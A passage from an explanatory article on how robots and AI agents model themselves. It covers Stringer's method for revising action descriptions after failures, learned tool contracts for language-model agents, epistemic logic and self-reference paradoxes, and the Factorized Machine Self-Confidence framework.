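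On the patrol, the starting state is at(0), and the goal is to be at waypoint 1 and no longer at waypoint 0. The planner's answer is

move(0,1), move(3,1).

The robot now uses move(0,1), despite its name, to reach waypoint 3, from which it can drive to waypoint 1. The rest of the patrol stays the same.

The patch works, but the robot can also drive straight from 0 to 3, so move(0,3), move(3,1) would work in two steps as well. The planner's patch sends the robot towards the obstacle on every lap and relies on the avoidance system to push it to waypoint 3 again. A person would probably choose the other route, but the planner compares plans only by their number of actions, so it ranks the two equally.

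If someone later clears the path, Stringer and colleagues expect the agent to correct its now-wrong description by the same process, since move(0,1) will "fail" to reach waypoint 3 until the threshold triggers another revision. This would not restore the original plan. By then, the plan depends on the first action leading to waypoint 3, so under the paper's rules the planner would look for another way to get there and could insert move(0,3). The robot would then still go to waypoint 1 through waypoint 3, although the direct path was open again.

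With the second log, there may be no patch. As Stringer explains, a robot that knows only the four moves of its patrol has no other way out of waypoint 0 once move(0,1) has no effect. If it can also drive from 0 to 2 and from 2 to 1, the planner uses those moves instead.

### Tests in simulation

The 2023 paper tests the method on a map with five waypoints, which the robot plans to visit in order from 0 to 4. The researchers changed the simulation so that move(0,1) led to waypoint 2. The four moves in the plan were always available, and each other move was available with a set probability. The team ran the simulation ten times at each probability and counted how often the agent patched its plan.

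From waypoint 2, the robot can always continue to 3 and 4, so a patch exists whenever at least one move leads into waypoint 1 from 2, 3 or 4. For comparison, if each of those three moves is available with probability p, a patch exists with probability 1 − (1 − p)³.

| Probability of each extra move | Successful patches in 10 runs | Patches expected from the map alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 2.7 |
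| 20% | 7 | 4.9 |
| 30% | 7 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 8 | 7.8 |
| 50% | 9 | 8.8 |
| 60% | 10 | 9.4 |
| 70% | 9 | 9.7 |
| 80% | 10 | 9.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 10.0 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 |

The results are close to what one would predict from the map alone. The agent apparently found a patch in nearly every case where one existed, so the test shows that the program works as designed. It gives little evidence of how often a real robot would have another route.

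Patches on sparse maps could also be long. In one run at 10 per cent, the only extra move was from 3 to 1. The robot therefore went to 2, 3 and 1 before visiting 2, 3 and 4 as planned, which lengthened the plan from four moves to six.

Stringer's thesis reports 1,950 further runs in three simulated environments, with 50 runs at each level of failure. A program picked moves at random and made each one lead to the wrong place. The agent had to complete a route anyway.

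| Environment | Routes completed with half of the moves failing | Routes completed with all moves failing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 waypoints, all directly connected | 100% | 99% |
| 9 waypoints, partly connected | 82% | 58% |
| Hallway with four rooms and a photo location | 32% | 8% |

A robot can complete its route even when every move fails, because a failed move in these tests generally still takes the robot somewhere, and always to the same place. Once the agent has learned that the move from A to B now leads to D, it can use that move to reach D. In the hallway, by contrast, only one move leads to the photo location and only one leads back, so if either goes wrong, the mission usually fails, whatever the agent learns.

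The thesis's abstract reports a 55 per cent average increase in agents completing their missions after every action had failed. The conclusions instead give 55 per cent as the share of agents that completed them, which matches the table, where the rates of 99, 58 and 8 per cent average 55. The tables of completion rates cover only agents using the new method, so they can't show an increase. Still, the improvement may well be large, because an agent that never revised its descriptions would have had little chance when every move led to the wrong place.

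These tests leave out much of what makes the problem hard. In the scenarios Stringer describes, the sensors are always right, and a single failure is enough to trigger learning, so the recency weights make no difference. Stringer had also hoped to test a physical robot, but pandemic restrictions prevented it.

In the tests, finding one patch took about a thirteenth of the time needed to replan everything on the smaller map, and about a fortieth on the larger one. These speedups roughly match the number of plans the agent would otherwise have had to rebuild.

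### Where the method goes wrong

Both the 2020 proposal and the 2023 program assume that the agent perceives its surroundings correctly. If a position sensor gets stuck and always reports waypoint 0, the robot may reach waypoint 1 every time and still record that the action failed and changed nothing. Stringer acknowledges that the agent would then learn that the action achieves nothing. The old description was right, but the method always treats the sensor as correct when the two conflict. The agent could discard every move it tries because of one broken part unrelated to its wheels.

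The log is short so that occasional failures over a long period don't add up to a deprecated action. But an action that the robot seldom uses may fail every time and never reach its threshold, because all actions share one log in Stringer's implementation and other entries push the failures out. On a route with four moves per lap, the log would need at least 13 places to hold failures of the same move from four successive laps. Stringer suggests a separate list for each action, which would largely solve this.

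The agent ignores successes when it chooses the new effect. If the log shows that an action succeeded 16 times and failed 4 times, a threshold of four failures leads the agent to deprecate the action and build the new description from those failures, although the old description was right 80 per cent of the time. A designer can prevent this by raising the threshold, but a STRIPS-style description cannot represent that an action usually works.

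The way the method groups results can also mislead it. It treats every set of belief changes as a single unit, as Stringer and colleagues point out. Suppose the robot fails four times. It ends up at waypoint 3 on the first three attempts and stays at waypoint 0 on the last. On the third attempt, it also happens to see a second robot. The log now contains three different results:

- "at waypoint 3", with a weight of 1 + 2 = 3
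- "at waypoint 3, and there is a second robot", with a weight of 3
- "no change", with a weight of 4

The agent would conclude that the action does nothing, though it led to waypoint 3 three times out of four. The researchers propose weighting each belief separately. The belief that the action leads to waypoint 3 would then have the highest weight, 6, and the agent would adopt it.

An action's effect may also depend on circumstances. For example, the inspection robot is more likely to end up at the entrance when the hallway is full of people. A good description would split the action into two cases with different preconditions. But the algorithm never changes preconditions. After enough afternoons with a crowded hallway, it would record that the drive to the fire exit leads to the entrance, even at night. Stringer and colleagues leave splitting descriptions to future work.

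Even when the new description is right, the patch may cause a later step in the plan to fail. Suppose a robot's usual path to a storeroom is blocked, and the planner sends it through a side door, which the robot leaves open. If the next step requires that door to be closed, that step fails. The planner had no information about the next step because it received only the description of the failed action. It also tries to reproduce all of that action's effects, including any the plan doesn't need, so it may miss an adequate patch. The proposed remedy is to work out from the whole plan what must be true at each point, and to give the planner that as its goal. A patched plan may also break a safety requirement that the original plan met, which is a reason to check it again before the robot uses it.

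An agent could settle some of these questions by experiment, as the four-legged Cornell robot did when it chose movements to distinguish between its candidate bodies. It could, for instance, retry a blocked path from time to time. Stringer rejects trial and error as unsafe because, for example, an arm that handles containers of radioactive waste might hit one while exploring. Stringer's agent therefore learns only from actions that its plans already call for. As a result, if a patch avoids the failed action altogether, the agent can't discover that the action works again. Even learning from ordinary use is too risky for some machines. If a drone's failing rotor makes it lose an extra ten metres of height in a manoeuvre, Stringer argues, a controlled stop would be safer than an attempt to recover.

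### Tools as actions

The list of tools in a language-model agent's instructions is also a set of action descriptions, though usually an incomplete one. Each entry gives the tool's name, a short description and its input format. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, observe that such entries explain how to call a tool but not when it is appropriate or what it will change. They add a "contract" that lists the information the tool requires, the information it produces, a risk label and, optionally, a cost. They take the idea of preconditions and effects directly from STRIPS.

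Writing contracts by hand for hundreds of tools would be slow, so Babu and Iyer have a language model infer them from the documentation and from records of what information was available before and after each past call. A separate program then uses the contracts to work out which tool the agent needs next, and hides the others.

A test of this used 100 invented tools for calendars, email and documents. With contracts from documentation alone, the program showed the correct next tool in 84.1 per cent of 283 steps and no tool in 7.8 per cent. With contracts that also drew on records of past calls, it showed the correct tool every time. For example, the documentation for a calendar search may describe the output as a list of events, whereas the tool that updates an event needs that event's identifier. The records show that the identifier is available after a search, so the program can determine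 that the search makes the update possible.

The contracts also helped agents finish their work. On 102 tasks, agents that saw all 100 tools succeeded 77.5 per cent of the time. With the learned contracts, they succeeded 98 per cent of the time and processed about a tenth as much text. With contracts written by hand, they succeeded 99 per cent of the time.

The perfect score in the first test is less impressive than it looks because the records came mainly from the benchmark's own correct solutions, and the test steps followed correct solutions too. The tools were simulated, and nearly all of the recorded calls had succeeded. So the experiment shows that an agent can learn what its tools do while they work normally, but not that it would revise a contract after a tool changed, which is the situation Stringer's method was designed for. Babu and Iyer note that failed calls could reveal missing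 preconditions, which Stringer's algorithm can't learn either.

Other systems record how reliable a tool is instead of what it does. *A Declarative Language for Building And Orchestrating LLM-Powered Agent Workflows* (2025) describes an agent that keeps a success probability for every tool, based on past use. It picks the tool with the highest value of

(similarity between tool and goal) × (probability that the tool succeeds).

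When similarity is multiplied by success rate, a tool with a similarity of 0.9 that works half the time scores 0.45. It ranks below a tool with a similarity of 0.7 that works 80 per cent of the time, which scores 0.56. This method handles unreliable actions, which a STRIPS-style description can't express. But a single number per tool doesn't show which tasks the tool is bad at, or what happens when it fails.

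The agent in *ToolMem* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps more detailed notes. Its tools are other AI models, such as image generators, whose results vary from task to task. After each scored example, a language model writes or revises short notes on what the tool does well or badly, for instance that one generator is good at rendering short text. Before a new task, the agent looks up the relevant notes.

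To test the notes, the researchers had the agent predict the score, from 1 to 5, that each tool's result would receive. Its average error was 28.7 per cent smaller for image generators and 14.8 per cent smaller for text models than that of an agent without notes. The notes helped most with weak tools. For the weakest image generator, the average error fell from 1.65 points to 0.94, but for one of the strongest text models it rose slightly.

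Choosing between two tools was harder. When one tool was better, the agent with notes identified it in 27 per cent of cases for text and 33 per cent for images, compared with 6 and 9 per cent without notes. Random guessing would be right half the time, and the agent presumably did worse because it often predicted the same score for both tools, which counted as a wrong answer. The notes contain information about the tools, but in these tests they were a poor basis for choosing between them.

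A third group of systems rewrites the tool descriptions themselves. The method in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) collects successful runs and failed ones, for example where the agent chose the wrong tool, gave it invalid inputs or stopped too early. It extracts general rules from both and uses them to improve the descriptions.

A run can fail even when the tool's description is correct, because the agent misread it or the service behind the tool was down. *DOCSCHISEL* (2026) therefore adds a diagnosis, in which a language model examines each failed run alongside the current description and the correct answer, and considers whether something other than the description caused the failure. The system plans changes to particular fields and writes a new version only after this diagnosis. It always starts from the original text, to reduce the risk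 that the meaning drifts over many rewrites. Stringer's method has no diagnosis and treats the description as faulty whenever the failures reach the threshold. However, the diagnosis in *DOCSCHISEL* needs the correct answer, which an agent at work usually doesn't have.

These learned descriptions are also harder for people to check than Stringer's. Anyone with the action log can redo the calculation of 3 against 7 and see why the agent revised its belief about move(0,1). A person can read a language model's rewritten description of a tool but can't recalculate it. Babu and Iyer recommend that people review learned contracts, especially for tools that send, delete or share data. Their results support this advice, since contracts inferred from documentation named nearly all of a tool's preconditions correctly but gave the right risk label only about two-thirds of the time.

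## How an agent can represent its own beliefs, and the logical limits

A correct action description for making a telephone call is useless to an agent that doesn't know the number. Before the agent can plan to get the number, it has to detect that it doesn't know it, which requires information about its own beliefs as well as about telephones.

An agent believes that Mike's number is 555 0142 if it stores that sentence and acts on it. It represents this belief if it also has a sentence about the belief, such as "I believe that Mike's number is 555 0142". The distinction matters most when a belief is missing. A program with no entry for Mike can't plan to find his number until it registers that the entry is missing. Once it concludes "I do not know Mike's number", it can look for a way to find out. As *Knowledge of Telephone Numbers* (1976) points out, it must also be able to infer that it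 will know the number after looking it up in a telephone book. McCarthy's list of what a robot should observe about itself covers both abilities.

Bolander (2003), in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, describes a robot that stacks blocks. Someone adds a striped block without updating the robot's beliefs, then tells the robot to put the striped block on the dotted one. The robot should ask where the striped block is, but it will do so only if it can examine its own beliefs and find that none gives the block's position. Amir and colleagues describe a similar case in which a system receives a question about a robot-vehicle competition. The system concludes that it doesn't know the answer, that it needs someone who does, and that a certain roboticist is a good person to ask.

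### Knowing enough to act

Robert Moore's *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action* (1980) analyzes how an agent's abilities depend on its knowledge. In its main example, almost anyone can physically turn a safe's dial to the right numbers, but only someone who knows the combination can open the safe that way. A STRIPS-style planner could list a separate knowledge precondition for each action, such as "knows the combination" for opening a safe and "knows the number" for phoning. Moore replaced all of these with the single principle that the agent must know what action to take. "Dial 11-22-33" identifies a specific action for anyone, but "dial the combination of the safe" identifies one only for someone who knows the combination.

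In logical notation, with K for "the agent knows that" and ∃x for "there is an x such that", the difference lies in the order of the symbols:

- K∃x (combination = x): the agent knows that the safe has some combination.
- ∃x K(combination = x): there is a particular combination that the agent knows to be the right one.

Moore then defined when an agent can achieve a goal with a plan. For a single action, the agent must know which action the plan refers to and that this action will achieve the goal. For two actions in a row, it must be able to use the first to reach a situation where it can achieve the goal with the second. If the plan branches on a condition, the agent must know whether the condition holds and be able to achieve the goal with the matching branch.

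The rule for two actions lets an agent start a plan before it knows every step. Suppose the agent knows that the combination to a safe is written on a piece of paper. It can't dial the combination yet, but it knows that it will be able to after reading the paper, so it can open the safe by reading and then dialling.

Planning of this kind also requires the agent to keep track of what it already knows. Suppose the last step depends on two facts, one that the agent knows and one that it can discover with a test. Before it starts, it has to predict that it will know both when it reaches that step. According to Moore, it can do so because it knows that it knows the first fact, and knows that it will still know it after the test.

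### A logic of belief about belief

Moore's logic of knowledge includes the principle that anything an agent knows is true. A robot can't guarantee this for the contents of its memory, so a logic of self-models has to deal with belief. Switching from knowledge to belief also affects introspection. If John believes something false, he doesn't know it, because nobody can know a falsehood. But he isn't aware that he doesn't know it, since he thinks it is true. John could more plausibly find out whether he *believes* something by examining his own mind.

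The standard logic of belief is KD45, named after its four principles, K, D, 4 and 5. B stands for "the agent believes that", ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", and → for "if … then".

| Principle | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| K (closure) | B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ) | If the agent believes φ, and believes that φ implies ψ, it believes ψ. |
| D (consistency) | ¬(Bφ ∧ B¬φ) | The agent never believes both a statement and its opposite. |
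| 4 (positive introspection) | Bφ → BBφ | If the agent believes something, it believes that it believes it. |
| 5 (negative introspection) | ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ | If the agent doesn't believe something, it believes that it doesn't believe it. |

A further rule makes the agent believe everything that the logic itself can prove.

Logicians usually interpret these formulas with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. An agent believes a statement if it is true in every world the agent considers possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* applies the same idea to knowledge, using the example of Zoe, who can't see the yard but can hear a hen clucking there. The dog never barks, so she can't tell whether it is there too. She therefore considers two worlds possible, one with the dog and one without. The hen is in both, so she knows it is in the yard. She doesn't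 know that the dog is there, and because her evidence would be the same in either world, she knows that she doesn't know.

Each principle apart from K, which holds automatically, corresponds to a condition on these worlds. Write xRy if the agent, when it is in world x, considers world y possible:

- D requires at least one y with xRy for every x.
- Principle 4 requires that if xRy and yRz, then xRz.
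- Principle 5 requires that if xRy and xRz, then yRz.

Together, axioms 4 and 5 mean that the agent would have the same beliefs in every world it considers possible. It is therefore always certain what it believes, even when it is unsure which of those worlds is real. The real world need not be one of them, so the agent's beliefs about its surroundings may be false.

### What perfect introspection assumes

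Logicians call the combination of axioms 4 and 5 perfect introspection. An agent with it can be ignorant or mistaken about the world, but never about its own beliefs.

A KD45 agent therefore believes, for any statement φ, that if it believes φ, then φ is true. In symbols, B(Bφ → φ) always holds. If the agent believes φ, it must also believe "if I believe φ, φ is true", because that follows from φ. If it doesn't believe φ, it believes that it doesn't, so it takes the "if" part to be false and the whole conditional to be true. A rover whose sensors have misled it before shouldn't have such confidence in its beliefs. It might reasonably believe each of the thousand entries in its map and also believe that at least one of them is wrong. KD45 doesn't allow this, because K would make the rover believe that all thousand entries are right, and D would then rule out the belief that one is wrong.

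Principle K requires even more. Combined with the rule about provable statements, it implies that the agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, a problem philosophers call logical omniscience. Suppose the paper in Moore's example shows a very large number, and the combination consists of its two prime factors. If the agent's beliefs include the laws of arithmetic, K implies that it believes the right combination as soon as it has read the paper, whereas a real program might have to compute for years to find it.

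Moore accepted that people don't know all the consequences of what they know. Moore therefore proposed treating closure, the assumption that they do, as plausible and dropping it if it leads to a contradiction. But Moore's worked examples apply closure without exception, on the grounds that the reasoning is so simple that any intelligent agent would manage it. In *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, Jago (2006) examines three attempts to avoid omniscience while keeping possible worlds. Jago argues that both of Jaakko Hintikka's attempts fail, and that Max Cresswell's can be repaired only by turning it into a model in which beliefs are sentences. This is close to how a BDI program works, since its beliefs are the sentences in its memory and whatever its rules have derived from them so far.

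Negative introspection is also hard to compute. Before a KD45 agent can conclude "I do not believe φ", it has to establish that φ doesn't follow from its beliefs. No program can do this in every case for predicate logic, the usual language for statements about "all" and "some". Real agents instead conclude only that they have looked for φ and not found it, and a language model may not have a list of beliefs to look through.

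A weaker rule asks only that the agent have no false beliefs of one particular kind:

Bφ → ¬B¬Bφ.

If the agent believes something, it may have no opinion about whether it holds that belief, but it won't think that it lacks the belief.

### Learning from the absence of a belief

An agent with access to its own beliefs can draw conclusions about the world from what it doesn't believe. Moore's example is the belief that one has no older brother. Most people never heard this from their parents or worked it out from evidence. They can infer it as follows, with b for "I have an older brother":

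1. If I had an older brother, I would believe that I had one: b → Bb.
2. I don't believe that I have one: ¬Bb.
3. So I don't have one: ¬b.

Moore called this autoepistemic reasoning and distinguished it from reasoning by default. An MIT graduate might conclude by default that he is probably an eldest son because most MIT graduates are. That conclusion could be wrong even if the statistic is right, whereas the conclusion of the brother argument must be true if both its premises are.

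If a brother later turns up, the person will believe that he exists, so the second premise will no longer be true and the person will have to withdraw the conclusion. The earlier inference is still valid. Moore compared statements about one's own beliefs to "I am hungry", which can be true at noon and false at two o'clock.

Moore's autoepistemic logic describes the beliefs that an ideal reasoner would end up with. They form a set T that meets three conditions:

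- T contains every logical consequence of its members.
- If φ is in T, then so is Bφ.
- If φ is not in T, then ¬Bφ is.

The beliefs must also be justified by the agent's starting premises, but this requirement doesn't always settle what the agent should believe. Suppose a robot starts with the rules "if I don't believe that Ann has the key, then Ben has it" and "if I don't believe that Ben has the key, then Ann has it". It could consistently believe only that Ben has the key, or only that Ann has it, and the logic gives no reason to prefer either.

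The brother argument most obviously fails when its first premise is false. A person's parents may have given up a son for adoption and never mentioned it. A robot can reasonably assume "if the path were blocked, I would know" about a corridor it patrols every hour, but not about one it has never visited.

It also fails if the agent has the information but hasn't used it. Suppose a program stores "Tom is my parents' son" and "Tom was born before me" but has never combined them. It searches for "I have an older brother", finds nothing, and wrongly concludes that it has none. An ideal reasoner can't make this mistake because T already contains every consequence. *Reasoning Situated in Time I* describes a logic for less ideal agents, in which reasoning takes time and the set of conclusions grows. The paper includes a working program for the brother problem. The logic tolerates contradictions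 between conclusions, so the agent can detect one and correct it as part of the same reasoning.

Default reasoning and autoepistemic reasoning are easy to confuse. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński argue in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning* that Raymond Reiter's default logic is actually a logic of the autoepistemic kind.

BDI programs use a much simpler version of the inference. A plan can have a condition such as "no belief that the path is blocked". To test it, the program searches its stored beliefs and anything its rules can derive from them, and the test succeeds if the search finds nothing. The search is usually quick, but the agent can't reason about its own ignorance or report it unless the programmer adds a step that stores the result as a belief.

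The test also leaves out the premise that makes the brother argument valid. A programmer who writes "if there is no belief that the path is blocked, drive" is assuming that the robot would know about a blockage, but that assumption appears nowhere in the program. Moore made a similar complaint about the planning systems of the 1970s, which often treated any statement they couldn't infer as false. A robot whose camera is off will have no belief that the path is blocked, so it will drive. Requiring the robot to believe that the path is clear before it drives avoids this, but makes it stop more often.

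### Beliefs that refer to themselves

In KD45 the symbol B always stands in front of a particular statement, so the logic cannot express claims about beliefs in general, such as "some of my beliefs are false" or "I know nothing about the striped block". Logicians allow such claims by giving every sentence a name, so that the agent can have beliefs about sentences just as it has beliefs about blocks. Bolander argues that strong introspection requires this step and shows how easily it leads to contradictions.

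Suppose the robot knows the sentence "I do not know any sentence about the striped block." This sentence mentions the striped block, so on a simple definition of "about" it is about the block. If the robot knows the sentence, then the sentence is true, and so the robot doesn't know it. The sentence is the obvious way to record that the robot has no information about the block, so the paradox can arise without anyone intending it. Bolander avoids this contradiction by changing the definition of "about", but no such change can remove a more general problem.

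If the agent's language includes basic arithmetic, numbers can serve as names for sentences. A standard result, the diagonalisation lemma, then guarantees that for any property the language can express, some sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that it has that property itself. In particular, there is a sentence β with

β ↔ ¬Kβ,

where ↔ means "if and only if". In effect, β means "the agent does not know this sentence".

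In 1963 Richard Montague used self-reference to show that four natural principles of knowledge are inconsistent. The agent knows only truths, it knows that it knows only truths, it knows basic arithmetic, and its knowledge is closed under K. Bolander gives a short proof, based on a slightly stronger assumption about arithmetic than Montague's:

1. Suppose the agent knows β. Then β is true, because the agent knows only truths.
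2. But if β is true, the agent doesn't know β. The supposition contradicts itself, so the agent doesn't know β.
3. The agent knows every principle used in the first two steps, so it can repeat them. It therefore knows that it doesn't know β.
4. The agent also knows that "I do not know β" is equivalent to β. It therefore knows β, which contradicts step 2.

One might hope to escape by giving up the claim that the agent's beliefs are true. Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that this isn't enough. Thomason's theorem concerns an agent that believes arithmetic, satisfies K, D and 4, and believes of each of its beliefs that it is true. Now β means "the agent does not believe this sentence", and the proof runs as follows:

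1. The agent reasons: "If I believed β, it would be true, and then I would not believe it. So I do not believe β."
2. It believes that this conclusion is equivalent to β, so it believes β.
3. By positive introspection, it believes that it believes β.
4. It now believes both that it believes β and that it doesn't, which D forbids.

Bolander proves a further version that replaces the assumption of self-trust with negative introspection. The agent still trusts each of its beliefs, because perfect introspection implies that it does. The proof shows that the principles of KD45 become inconsistent once the agent believes arithmetic and can refer to its own sentences. KD45 is consistent in its usual form because it can't express β.

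### What the paradoxes leave possible

The theorems rule out an agent whose language can name its own sentences and whose beliefs obey all the listed principles for every sentence. An agent can avoid the contradiction by giving up any one of these features.

A designer can weaken the principles. Philosophers disagree about which one to give up, and *The Paradox of the Knower revisited* (2014) examines a debate about the role of closure. Partial introspection is another option. For example, an agent that believes arithmetic and satisfies K and the weaker introspection rule can avoid contradiction by not believing β. In that case β is true, and the agent has missed a truth about itself. As Bolander notes, another agent can know such a sentence without difficulty, because the sentence isn't about that agent.

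Alternatively, the designer can keep the principles and apply them to fewer sentences. Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque proved that both Montague's and Thomason's principles are consistent if they cover only sentences in which "knows" or "believes" applies to a particular, fully stated sentence. This permits "I know that I do not know that the striped block is on the white block", but not "I know nothing about the striped block". To allow more, Bolander draws a graph with an arrow from every sentence to each sentence it refers to. A sentence refers to itself if a path of arrows leads from it back to itself. Bolander uses these graphs to identify larger sets of sentences that the agent can safely reason about.

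An agent's beliefs can also be divided into layers. The bottom layer concerns only the world, the next concerns beliefs in the bottom layer, and so on. A sentence that means "I do not believe this sentence in layer 1" belongs to layer 2. It is true because layer 1 can't contain it, and the agent can believe it in layer 2 without contradiction. But no sentence can cover the agent's beliefs in all layers at once, so the agent has to state "some of my beliefs are false" separately for each layer.

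In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so an agent with contradictory beliefs that applied this logic without restriction could justify any action. The step-by-step logic of *Reasoning Situated in Time I* doesn't have this property, so the agent has time to find the contradiction and repair it.

### Predicting one's own choice

Self-reference also limits what an agent can predict about its own behaviour. Suppose that designers want to make a security robot's route hard to predict. Before each patrol, the robot predicts whether it will go left or right, and then it goes the other way. Its prediction is always wrong, and a faster processor or more accurate data about itself wouldn't help.

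With two routes and two possible predictions, there are only four ways in which the choice can depend on the prediction:

| How the robot chooses | After predicting "left" | After predicting "right" | Which predictions come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | left | left | only "left" |
| Always goes right | right | right | only "right" |
| Does what it predicted | left | right | both |
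| Does the opposite | right | left | neither |

So the argument shows only that no method of self-prediction works for every possible agent, because one can always build an agent that consults the method and then does the opposite of what it predicts. It leaves open whether particular agents can predict their own choices. The usual proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop has the same form.

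A robot that has to predict its own choice before making it can't do so by simulating itself exactly. The simulated robot would also have to predict its choice first, which would require another simulation inside the first, and so on without end, so the robot would never finish its prediction.

Predicting with probabilities can help. Suppose the robot predicts that it will go left with probability p, and let f(p) be its actual chance of going left after making that prediction. The prediction is accurate if f(p) = p. If f is continuous, so that a tiny change in the prediction never makes the robot's behaviour jump, an accurate prediction always exists. The difference f(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, so it must equal zero somewhere from 0 to 1.

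Suppose a robot predicts that it will go left with probability p, and this prediction changes its actual chance of going left to f(p). If f(p) = 1 − p, the robot can accurately predict 0.5, but this gives its operators no information about which way it will go. If f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, the accurate prediction is 0.6, which is slightly more informative. But if the robot goes right whenever p is at least 0.5 and left otherwise, f(p) jumps from 1 to 0 at p = 0.5, and no prediction is accurate.

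The argument also assumes that the robot has access to the prediction before it chooses. An outside observer with a copy of the program and its inputs could predict the route correctly, as long as the prediction doesn't reach the robot in time to affect the choice. Designers who need reliable predictions from the robot itself can likewise keep the prediction away from the part of the program that chooses the route.

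## How an agent estimates its own chance of success

A robot that can predict which route it will take still has to estimate whether it will reach the end. Its action descriptions give the intended result of driving from one waypoint to the next, but not how often the drive succeeds. The robot therefore needs a self-assessment, which is an estimate of its own competence at the task.

Suppose a rover has tried to cross 500 similar sand ripples and succeeded 350 times. It estimates a 70 per cent chance of crossing the next one, and the remaining uncertainty comes mostly from variation in the sand. Another 500 attempts would make the estimate more precise, but the outcome of the next attempt would be just as uncertain. A second rover also estimates 70 per cent, but it relies on slip probabilities that an engineer guessed before launch, and its route planner ran out of time halfway through the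 search. Its true chance could be 20 per cent or 95 per cent. Operators should not treat the two estimates alike, because better data and more computing time would improve the second one a great deal.

### Five sources of confidence

Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, keep these kinds of doubt apart in a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. They developed it mainly for agents that derive their policy from a Markov decision process. In their running example, a driverless truck delivers doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it and steal the load. A human supervisor, who doesn't know how the truck's software works, has to approve or cancel each run before it starts. The framework covers five factors:

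- **Outcome assessment:** how good the likely results are, given the truck's model and policy
- **Solver quality:** how good the policy is compared with one from a more powerful planning program
- **Model validity:** how well the model's predictions match what happens on the road
- **Alignment with user intent:** whether the truck's goals and rewards capture what the supervisor wants
- **Historical performance:** what earlier runs by this truck or similar ones add to the estimate

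A person sets a standard for each factor, and the agent computes how far it expects to exceed or miss that standard. The same truck may be competent by a patient customer's standard but not by that of a customer who needs the doughnuts in ten minutes.

### Scoring simulated deliveries

The truck's model gives it −100 points for every time step on the road, −1,000 if the gang catches it, and +1,000 for reaching the destination. To assess the outcome of a run, the program does the following:

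1. It simulates the delivery many times under the truck's policy.
2. It adds up the points in each simulated run to get a total, z.
3. It compares each total with z*, the lowest total that the supervisor would accept.
4. It computes U, the average amount by which runs exceed z*, counting runs below z* as zero.
5. It computes L, the average amount by which runs fall short of z*, counting runs above z* as zero.

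In its simplest form, the score is

outcome assessment = (U − L) ÷ (U + L).

The score is 1 if every run beats the standard, −1 if every run misses it, and 0 if the gains and shortfalls balance. In one of the paper's test cases, the total is equally likely to be −5 or 25, and the standard is 0. Averaged over all runs, the gain above the standard (U) is 12.5 and the shortfall below it (L) is 2.5, so the score is (12.5 − 2.5) ÷ (12.5 + 2.5), or two-thirds.

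For the truck, a standard of 0 means arriving within ten steps without meeting the gang. Suppose the truck arrives after four steps in 700 of 1,000 simulated runs, and the gang catches it after three steps in the other 300. A delivery is worth 1,000 − 400 = 600 points and a capture −1,000 − 300 = −1,300. So U is 0.7 × 600 = 420, L is 0.3 × 1,300 = 390, and the score is 30 ÷ 810, or about 0.04. The score is almost neutral even though the truck succeeds in 70 per cent of runs, because a capture loses more than twice as many points as a delivery gains.

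The same 1,000 runs produce very different scores under other standards:

| Lowest acceptable total | What it requires | U | L | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −500 | Arrive within 15 steps | 770 | 240 | 0.52 |
| 0 | Arrive within 10 steps | 420 | 390 | 0.04 |
| 400 | Arrive within 6 steps | 140 | 510 | −0.57 |

Israelsen and colleagues simulated a typical delivery 10,000 times with the best possible policy. The gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck got through, so the score was negative. Since no policy could have done better, the low score reflected the road network and the starting positions. On other maps, the score rose with the number of escape routes.

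However, very different risks can produce the same score. An even chance of gaining or losing 10 points scores 0, and so does an even chance of gaining or losing 1,000. A score of 0.5 could mean a 90 per cent chance of gaining 10 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 30, or a 10 per cent chance of gaining 90 points and a 90 per cent chance of losing about 3. A supervisor might approve one of these runs and cancel the other. The agent could instead report separate scores for separate outcomes, such as capture and lateness. It could also report only the odds of meeting the standard, which for the truck above are 7 to 3, and ignore how far the result falls above or below it.

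### Checking the planner and the model

A program can calculate the best policy exactly for a small road network. Larger networks have too many combinations of truck and gang positions for this, so the truck uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible moves a limited number of steps ahead and chooses the most promising one.

To rate such a planner, Israelsen and colleagues simulate deliveries with it and with a "trusted" planner that has more time or computing power, then compare the two sets of total rewards. The score depends on which planner earns more on average, how much the two sets overlap, and how large the difference is relative to the full range of rewards. It runs from 0 to 2, and 1 means the truck's planner is as good as the trusted one.

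| Steps the planner looks ahead | Score on a network of 13 intersections | Score on a network of 45 intersections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.43 |

The trusted planner looked 9 steps ahead on the smaller network and 25 on the larger. A planner that looks 10 steps ahead is as good as the trusted one on the smaller network but much worse on the larger, so an agent that carried its confidence from one network to the other would be badly wrong. The 0.83 for looking a single step ahead seems odd, but the researchers suggest that moderate foresight makes the truck hesitate, which loses points, while almost no foresight keeps it moving.

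On the road, the truck can't run the trusted planner for comparison. If it could, it would use that planner's policy. The team therefore used the trusted planner to solve 341 randomly generated delivery problems and trained neural networks on the results. Given a new problem, the networks predict the average and spread of the rewards the trusted planner would earn, and the truck compares its own simulated rewards with this prediction.

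The supervisor needs both scores. In one test, on a map with several escape routes, the researchers stopped the planning program before it had found a good policy. Every simulated run ended below zero, so the outcome score was −1. That was an accurate forecast for the unfinished policy, but a supervisor who saw only that score might conclude that the roads were too dangerous, when the program needed more time.

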